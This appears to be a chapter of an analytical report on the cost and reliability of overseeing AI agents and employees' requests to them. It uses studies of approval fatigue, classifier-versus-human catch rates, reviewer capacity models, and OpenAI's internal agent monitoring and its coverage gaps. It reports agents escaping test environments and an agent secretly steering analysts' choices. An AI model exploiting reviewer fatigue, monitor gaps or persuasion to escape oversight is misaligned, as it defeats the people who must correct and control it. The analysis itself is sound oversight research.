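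Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who used AI to help them review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, so the percentages may not describe the whole company.

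### From written code to released software

If human stages limit the gain from delegation, output should rise much less at the end of a process than at the start. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

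Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At zero, extra code would be useless without proportionally more human effort, so 0.25 means that code is a poor substitute for that effort. In such a model, even unlimited automation of the early stages produces only a finite gain at the end, for the same reason that an instant agent couldn't produce more than a 6-fold gain in the example above.

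Review is only one of the human stages between a commit and a release. People also have to decide what to build, combine the pieces and judge when the product is ready. The gap between 180% and 30% is therefore evidence that human stages matter, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to review. The study mainly covers public projects, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other kinds of work. They add that newer tools already help with later stages, so the gap may shrink.

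### Reviewers' share of the bill

Human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank, according to *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide from the consulting firm McKinsey. Use of the AI model accounts for 20% to 25%. Variable costs rise with each task, so these shares leave out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

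If these figures are right, halving human oversight would cut a bank's variable costs by more than a third, while getting the model for free would cut them by a quarter at most. A company looking for savings will therefore look at its reviewers first. McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need human attention and reviews are simpler. This is sensible advice for catching errors, but it could also remove the only person who sees a dishonest request.

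Oversight can take most of the budget and still leave delegation worthwhile. For opening a bank account, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs and describes two to four teams of people providing oversight. It estimates that the total cost per customer would fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. These figures are an illustration based on standard benchmarks, not a particular bank's accounts, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting agents. But the estimate is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which reviewing a minority of tasks preserves most of the gain.

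### Interruption

Many observers are colleagues with jobs of their own, so reviewing an agent's work can interrupt theirs. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they had been fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they had been working on security or the overall design of a system.

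Suppose a finance colleague checks 20 requests a day at 10 minutes each, and loses 10 minutes every time she returns to her own work. Checking and recovery take 200 minutes each, which together fill most of her day. If she reviews in two sittings instead, recovery falls to 20 minutes. But if requests arrive evenly and she sits down every four hours, each one waits two hours on average before she starts, or 40 hours in total across the 20 tasks. Reviewing in two sittings therefore suits routine tasks better than a task that is holding up a shipment. Recovery may be quicker in finance than in programming.

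Part-time reviewers notice the effect on their other work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. 56% said they felt more drained by reviewing than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% did not.

### Worry about delegated work

People can save time by delegating and still find supervision tiring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of 203 developers, 83% said that AI agents reduced their workload. Half of the 203 said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

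Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *When AI works, employees worry*, surveyed 642 people who used AI at work at least weekly and worked partly or mostly from home. They asked how much people relied on delegating to AI, and seven weeks later they asked about vigilance, meaning how much people kept monitoring and worrying about delegated work outside working hours. People who relied more on delegation were more vigilant (a correlation of 0.55), more vigilant people brooded more about work (0.45), and people who brooded more recovered less well (−0.50).

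Each link is fairly strong, but the correlation between relying on delegation and recovery is only −0.20, so reliance alone accounts for about 4% of the variance in recovery. The researchers measured vigilance, brooding and recovery in the same survey, so the links may exist simply because tired people worry more about everything. The survey is therefore weak evidence that delegating to AI keeps people from recovering after work.

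The people in this study worried about the quality of work they had delegated, so they were principals rather than observers. An observer who approves a request takes on some responsibility for it, which might ease the principal's worry or might leave both people worrying about the same task.

### What happens when the prompts go away

Letting software do the checking can reduce these costs. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans. Under the old default, the agent asked the user for permission before many steps. Now a classifier checks each step and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among its business customers, people who use automatic checks complete about 25% more pull requests.

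These customers chose the setting themselves, so they may be more experienced or have more routine work than those who didn't. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, doesn't explain in the announcement how it made the comparison. The figure is also for pull requests rather than releases, and the findings of Demirer and colleagues suggest that the gain in finished software would be smaller.

The extra pull requests also add to reviewers' queues, so removing one wait can lengthen the wait for review. Suppose a reviewer can handle six pull requests an hour and has been receiving 4.4, so that each takes about 38 minutes on average from submission to completed review. If submissions rise by 25%, she receives 5.5 an hour and the average rises to two hours.

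The prompts wouldn't have stopped the sales manager, who was the one answering them. The classifier might not have either, since it checks whether an action matches what the user wants.

### When a check pays for itself

A review can save more time than it takes, because if the reviewer catches a mistake early, nobody has to undo the work built on it. Suppose a 10-minute check can prevent an error that would take two hours to fix later. The check saves time overall if the reviewer catches such an error in more than one task out of twelve.

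There is some evidence that people find problems worth fixing early. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Reading one plan takes far less attention than answering dozens of prompts, and rejecting a bad plan stops the agent from spending an hour on it. These figures don't show how much time users save, and some users may reject a workable plan because they have changed their minds. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated earlier checks, such as making authors check their own work before submitting it, among the most helpful ways to cope with the load. This moves some of the work from the reviewer to the author, and the survey didn't measure whether the total fell.

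Other evidence suggests that better results don't always come faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. When software simulated the people, communication problems also made tasks take more steps.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, compared having a cheap model write drafts for a reviewer to check with having a better model do the same work alone. No errors got through either way, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. This suggests that using a better agent may be a cheaper way to avoid errors than checking a worse one, though the reviewers were AI models rather than people and the test covered only 20 sets of work.

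Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give weak evidence in the same direction. When human review became less frequent and less thorough, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. If review had been preventing a lot of repair work, reducing it should have led to more repairs. But many kinds of defect don't lead to reversals, and automated review, which was expanding at the same time, may have caught some of the defects that people used to catch.

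### Checking requests instead of errors

All the costs measured in this section come from people or software checking work done by or with AI for problems such as bugs, unsuitable designs and dangerous commands. None of these studies measured the cost to an observer of checking a principal's request for dishonesty. Observers in the experiment by Purcell and colleagues paid to flag a request, but the researchers set that price, so it doesn't measure working time. The risk experts in McKinsey's bank example are the closest to such observers, but they review what the agents did with a customer's application, and no employee there has asked for anything improper.

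Checking a request could take less time than checking the work. An observer can read "book the October orders in September" in a few seconds, while a reviewer might need an hour to understand a large change to a program. A vague request would take much longer to check, because the observer would also have to find out what the agent did.

The argument that checks pay for themselves is also much weaker for dishonest requests, which are probably rarer than errors. Suppose one request in a thousand is dishonest, and observers recognize 80% of dishonest requests and flag half of those they recognize. They would have to check 2,500 requests for each report. At 10 minutes each, that is about 417 hours of work, or $25,000 at $60 an hour. If one request in a hundred were dishonest, a report would cost $2,500. Deterrence could make the spending more worthwhile, but the benefit is mostly prevented harm,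 often to people outside the company, and won't show up as time saved.

Delay may also undermine observation. An honest employee whose 5-minute task has to wait two hours for approval has a good reason to paste it into a personal chatbot. Permission prompts have had a similar effect. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic checks because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. If many honest employees avoid the official system because it is slow, the company sees fewer delegations of every kind, and the sales manager's use of a private chatbot no longer looks unusual.

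## How reliably human reviewers catch problems

The calculations so far have assumed that observers recognise 80% of the unethical requests they read. That figure is invented, and there seems to be no measurement of the real rate for requests made to AI agents. The closest evidence comes from people who review what an agent is about to do, usually an agent working for them. They miss enough problems that 80% looks optimistic.

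### A dangerous command among routine ones

Before Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it compared them with the permission prompts they were replacing. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

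The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind the automatic checks blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole picture:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both the classifier and the human reviewers would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The reviewers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught. They blocked six of the 116 it missed, but would have blocked about 16 if the two had made unrelated mistakes.

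Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they went along, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

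Fatigue can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands, though, because even early in a session they approved about five out of six. Plenty of breaks might stop the catch rate falling from 17% to 5%, but reviewers would still catch only about 17%.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in the announcement that justified the new default. It built the classifier to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so the test covered what the classifier does best. The announcement does not list the commands.

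Anthropic also gives no rate of false alarms, meaning harmless commands that the classifier blocked by mistake. That matters because a reviewer can catch 89% of dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything. Only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, included a block, which is some evidence that the classifier wasn't doing this. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

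The testers had less at stake than most users. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read a command more carefully than someone paid to work on a stranger's code. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. I don't know which effect is larger, but only a very large one would bring 13.6% near 80%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. When people approved the steps by hand, 6.3% of sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic checks. Users mostly chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different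 kinds of work.

When the goal is to monitor principals, the bigger limitation is that this comparison leaves out harmful actions the user explicitly requested. If the sales manager told an agent to backdate fourteen orders and it did so, the session would not count against either system. The experiment has the same gap, because nobody had asked for the dangerous command. The comparison and the experiment both measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

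### What the reviewer has to judge

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure, and 97% according to its August figure. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. They look more worrying alongside the experiment and users' settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that exempted some commands from review, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

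The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A user reviewing a plan has to decide whether it describes what they want, which they know better than anyone, while reviewing a permission prompt often means working out what a line of code will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an April 2026 analysis, covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run. Because people only report cases that went wrong, the analysis can't show how often review worked.

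Reviewers catch far more problems when the approval prompts are clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

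Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language and showed participants only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for actions the user hadn't requested, so participants had reason to stay alert. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. Some approvals weren't mistakes either. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

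Participants judged their own protection poorly. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. Their reported sense of control was not reliably lower than that of the other participants. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference between groups is uncertain.

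Rejecting a plan may also involve less independent judgement than the 39% suggests. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, 50 experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told the agent which option to favour. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

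Since both options were reasonable, following the agent wasn't an error. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the study covered one task and the researchers had set the agents up to take sides. The result still matters for an observer who reads an agent's account of a request instead of the request. If the account describes the sales manager's fourteen changes as "corrected booking dates", the observer starts from the agent's interpretation.

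### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users review less before the agent acts and step in more often while it is working. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

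Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but switch to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It cares more that people are in a position to intervene.

This is plausible, and the 13.6% figure supports the part about approvals. But Anthropic also recorded why people interrupted, and few of the common reasons seem to involve catching danger. The largest group, 32%, wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some other users had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more guidance. The interruption rate shows that experienced users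 are paying some attention, but not whether they would notice one harmful step among hundreds.

Watching agents could make approvals worse, because developers who rely on watching and interrupting may read the remaining approval requests less closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists this as a hypothesis for future studies, and nobody has tested it yet.

Anthropic also points out that software suits this style of supervision unusually well because developers can run the code to see whether it works. A compliance officer has no comparable test for whether the sales manager's request is honest.

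### When sending more cases to a person makes things worse

If reviewers tire, the number of cases they receive affects how well they handle each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a guard, a piece of software that scores each action an agent proposes and either lets it run or sends it to a person. The person's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many cases they have already reviewed:

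r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th.

Turan applied this formula to 125 proposed actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending fewer actions means the guard wrongly allows some dangerous ones itself, but the reviewer spends less attention on harmless actions and is less tired when a dangerous one arrives.

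Turan says that this simulated result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires in this way, and that no human study has fitted the curve. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, since Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% early on.

The conclusion also depends on having a guard that can pick out at least some of the harmless cases. Without one, reading more still helps, but by less and less. Suppose the formula held for the compliance officer, with a capacity of 25, and she read requests picked at random. Reading 80 in a day would be worth about 52 perfect readings, and reading 160 would be worth about 68. Doubling coverage would therefore raise the number of dishonest requests she recognises by only about 31%, because her average recognition rate would fall from 65% to 42%. Two officers reading 80 each would be worth about 103 perfect readings, so splitting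 the load between fresh readers would be much better than asking one person to work faster.

Turan also questions whether there is a right answer for reviewers to find. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and labelled the same 125 actions as each. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer marked 45 actions as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87. Turan treats the three as stand-ins for people, but some of their disagreement must come from being told to take different attitudes. The die-roll experiments are better evidence that people differ, because outside raters saw dishonesty in more of the instructions than the people who wrote them did.

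### How agents can weaken the people who oversee them

A tired reviewer recovers after a break, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry about a loss that builds up over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use an agent to finish a task must also check its work, which arrives faster than anyone can read it. Users fall back on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent summary or code that passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, they get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983, because as a system gets better, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people are least ready for rare events,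 which is when they are needed most.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve any account that is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such accounts, which will be harder to check.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Decades of research on automation have found that operators lose track of systems they rarely have to control. The claim that AI agents erode users' skills rests partly on developers' own reports and on early studies of other AI tools. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise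 while the work moves on. Anthropic's usage figures suggest that people do adapt, by approving less and watching more, but they don't show that people catch as many problems that way.

Passi and Singh say that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs to know what it can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. Companies tend to supply the last of these, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. But being able to step in doesn't help people who can't tell when they should.

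One of the scientists in a fruit-fly study, referred to as Ryo, checked his agent's work by looking at a plot instead of reading its log. The agent had to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The left and right front legs should move in opposite directions, so if the plot showed otherwise, Ryo knew that something earlier had gone wrong. This check could miss an indexing error, however. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixed them up would shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked right.

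A compliance officer could use similar cues. If an agent moves a batch of booking dates back across the end of a quarter, the change is worth checking regardless of the agent's summary. Like Ryo's plot, this would catch one kind of problem with little effort and miss others, such as subscriptions the agent renewed without asking the customers.

Passi and Singh also warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting failures. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system failure they had no means to prevent. An officer with three minutes per request and no power to stop any of them would be in that position.

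### Reviewers of agents and observers of people

Nearly all the reviewers in these studies were checking an agent, most of them while trying to get something else done. An observer who reads the sales manager's requests, by contrast, has no other task and gains nothing if the orders go through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation, so that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. It removes one strong reason to approve requests without reading them.

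A finance colleague may also see fewer cases. If she is copied into three threads a week, she won't suffer from approval fatigue. A full-time reader who handles 160 requests a day could, since Anthropic's testers blocked only 5% after 50 prompts.

A blunt request can be easier to judge than a command, and Yan's participants did fairly well with plain descriptions. But alertness won't help a reviewer much with a vague request, because the text may not show what the manager meant.

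Reviewers find rare problems harder to catch. If one request in a thousand is dishonest, a reviewer who reads 160 a day will see one about every six working days. That rate is closer to the one in Anthropic's experiment, which had a single dangerous command in a session, than to the one in Yan's, where more than a third of the actions were out of bounds.

Suppose observers recognised dishonest requests at the rates from these two experiments, with 5% coverage and a 50% flagging rate as before. At Yan's 59.6%, the catch probability would be about 1.5% instead of 2%, and the penalty needed to deter a manager from chasing a $2,000 bonus would rise from $98,000 to about $132,000. At Anthropic's 13.6%, the catch probability would be about 0.3% and the penalty about $586,000. Neither experiment measured recognition of dishonest requests, so these figures only illustrate how much the catch probability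 and penalty depend on the recognition rate, which companies don't know.

Users who review an agent's commands also risk very little by saying no, because a wrong rejection loses them only a few seconds and they can ask again. An observer who wrongly flags the sales manager has accused a colleague of fraud, and even a correct report may have bad consequences for her. These risks give her a reason to decide that an ambiguous request was probably innocent. She may therefore recognize fewer problems and also report fewer of those she recognizes, and a company that looks only at reports couldn't distinguish the two.

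A company could measure recognition directly by planting test cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and treating misses as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training. Anthropic's vendor did much the same when it swapped the commands. For a compliance officer, the company could mix a few invented dishonest requests, some blunt and some vague, into her daily reading. Seeing such requests more often might also keep her alert. Mitchell and colleagues caution that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

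Planted requests would be less useful for measuring flagging, because the officer can report a request from an invented employee without risking a working relationship. If the company used a real manager's name instead, it would be inviting her to accuse someone who has done nothing wrong.

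## Dividing observation between software and people

A company can't read every request that its staff make to AI agents, so it has to decide which ones are worth a person's time. Reading a request pays for itself, on average, when

p × s × f × H > c

Here p is the chance that the request is unethical, s and f are the recognition and flagging rates, H is the harm that a report prevents, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unethical, observers recognise 80% of those and flag half of the ones they recognise, and each report prevents $5,000 of harm. Reading one request prevents 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $2 of harm on average. Three minutes of an observer's time at $40 an hour also costs $2, so reading requests at random just breaks even.

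The rule counts everyone's losses. If $4,000 of the $5,000 would fall on customers or shareholders, a company that cared only about its own money would value the look at 40 cents and skip it. The rule leaves out deterrence, which could make looking worth more.

Observers who recognised and reported every unethical request would raise the value of a look to $5. Choosing more carefully which requests to look at can raise it much further, because p starts so low.

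### What software screening changes

Suppose software reads all 10,000 of a day's delegations, 10 of which are unethical, and flags 90% of the unethical requests and 1% of the others. It flags nine unethical requests and about 100 honest ones, so about 8% of the flagged cases are unethical. Having a person review a flagged case is therefore worth about $165.

A compliance officer could read all 109 flagged cases in about five and a half hours and would report three or four of the ten unethical requests. Reading a random 5% of delegations would take 25 staff hours a day and produce one report every five days.

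At $165 per look, the officer can justify spending more than three minutes on a case. Half an hour costs $20 and gives her time to check what the agent did and whether there is an innocent explanation. But spending half an hour on every flagged case would take 54 hours a day, so she would have to reserve it for cases that still look wrong after a first reading.

These results depend heavily on how common unethical requests are:

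| Unethical requests | Flagged cases that are real | Value of a look at a flagged case | Value of a look at a random request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | $952 | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | $165 | $2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | $18 | $0.20 |

The bottom row may be the realistic one. RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection*, which draws on material from the compliance software company Theta Lake, says that real misconduct often makes up less than 0.01% of monitored company messages. At that rate, software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a supplier's accuracy figure.

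Reducing false alarms would raise the share of flagged requests that are unethical more than reducing missed cases would. If the software caught 99% of unethical requests instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it raised false alarms on 0.1% of honest requests instead of 1%, the share would rise to 47%. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* works through a similar example, in which a language model searches reports for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened.

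Current AI models may produce more false alarms than the example assumes. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had models audit transcripts of AI agents that human reviewers had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of clean transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the agents that cheated on a test and about 80% of those that hid their abilities. A screen for dishonest requests that caught 80% with 5% false alarms would flag eight dishonest requests and about 500 honest ones a day. Reading them would take 25 hours, as long as reading the random 5% sample, but the observers would see eight dishonest requests a day instead of one every two days.

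Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not to catching nearly every case. Even the estimate is difficult when misbehaviour is rare. In the example, the software flags about 1.1% of all requests, and almost all of them are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean that two requests in 1,000 were unethical, not one. The company would need people to read some flagged cases before it could trust the estimate.

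### What a false accusation costs

With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest employee who delegates 200 tasks a month has only about a 13% chance of a month without a flag. A flag therefore justifies reading the request but not suspecting the employee. False alarms will also be more frequent for some employees than others. An accounts clerk whose job includes correcting booking dates might set off the software every week.

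The serious harm occurs when the officer reports someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose she wrongly reports 2% of the honest requests in her pile, or two a day. More than a third of the people she reported would then be innocent. If each false accusation did $5,000 of harm, including the cost of the investigation and the employee's distress, the value of looking at a flagged case would fall by about $92, to $73. If each did more than about $9,000 of harm, the company would do better not to look at flagged cases.

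Random reading has much less room for error. Each reading is worth only $2, so one false accusation in 2,500 readings would cancel the benefit, even before counting the reader's pay.

A private question to the manager could clear up many innocent cases before they became accusations. It would also warn a guilty manager, who could delete messages or prepare an excuse. The officer could reduce this risk by checking the customers' own records before she speaks to him. That takes longer, but she has time for it if there are only a few such cases a day.

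### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI runs one of the largest known systems of this kind. In March 2026 it reported that a version of GPT-5.4 was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company. The monitor had access to the whole conversation, the agent's reasoning and every tool the agent used. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

According to IT Brief Australia, the system covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. People therefore had to look at fewer than one session in 10,000. The software caught everything that employees had separately reported, as well as other cases. This is encouraging but a fairly weak test, since employees can only report what they notice,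 and nobody knows how much the software and employees both missed.

Two outside groups, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the system's coverage in July and August. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, which is close to OpenAI's own figure. For a broader set of internal agents running on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reports. *OpenAI* (Diario TI, 2026) reports the testers' finding that the software may also have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have reviewed between May and July.

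OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. It covers all internal Codex traffic, and every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes up to four stages of monitoring. Classifiers that need little compute look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent reconstructs any case the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, software also compares the conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, before alerting a person. Codex traffic goes straight to the AI reviewer.

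When OpenAI replayed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the real breach. In September, the monitors caught another agent within 15 minutes of its reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The September case is better evidence, because the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction of an incident it already knew about. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates.

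False alarms still limit what people can do. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Most others reach people only in working hours, and OpenAI has turned off immediate alerts for internal Codex traffic. The 30-minute promise from March therefore doesn't describe how the company handles that traffic now.

Monitoring by software also costs money. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses while developing models. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate the Hugging Face incident because the agents had left about 1,300 very long transcripts. An employer with short, ordinary requests would pay far less, but the value-of-observation rule applies to software as well as to people.

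A system like this might not catch the sales manager, because an agent that backdates fourteen orders on request has done what its user wanted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists the failures its tests look for, which include getting round restrictions, misleading users and exceeding permissions. The list does not include complying with a user's dishonest request. An AI reviewer might still notice the false dates and treat them as deception, but it might equally conclude that the manager had authorised the change.

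An employer could reuse most of the system by having the reviewer judge whether the person's request was honest instead. It would also have to change who gets the alert. In OpenAI's version for outside customers, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. If the user is the sales manager, he only learns to try something else. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which would be much more useful here.

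### Why some checks should stay random

In the screening example, the software clears about 9,890 requests a day, one of which is unethical. Reading a cleared request is therefore worth about 20 cents but costs $2, so under the value-of-observation rule the officer should never read one.

But the company knows that the software misses one request a day only because the example stipulates it. A real company couldn't find this out by reading flagged cases, because they exclude everything the software missed. Planted test requests help with the kinds of dishonesty the company has thought of, but only reading requests at random could reveal the other kinds.

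OpenAI has its AI reviewer check a random 5% of the activity that its cheap classifiers clear, because it is still finding out whether those classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. An employer could likewise have a better model read a sample of what the cheap one cleared.

A person can check a smaller sample of the requests the software clears. An officer who reads 160 requests a day could cover the 109 flagged cases and 51 cleared ones chosen at random. After about 12 weeks she would have read 3,000 cleared requests. If she found nothing unethical in them, the 3/n rule for clean samples would still allow for about ten missed unethical requests a day. The software catches nine a day, so three months without finding a miss couldn't rule out that it was missing more than half. This is slow, but without the sample the company would learn nothing about the software's misses.

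Very small samples can miss incidents entirely. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked part of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one transcript from an incident spanning 100 transcripts is about 18%.

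Random checks also prevent bias in the risk scores. If the company reads only the sales team's requests, it will find misconduct only there, and software trained on those findings will assign higher scores to sales and lower scores to everyone else. A random sample corrects this because it includes people the company had no reason to suspect.

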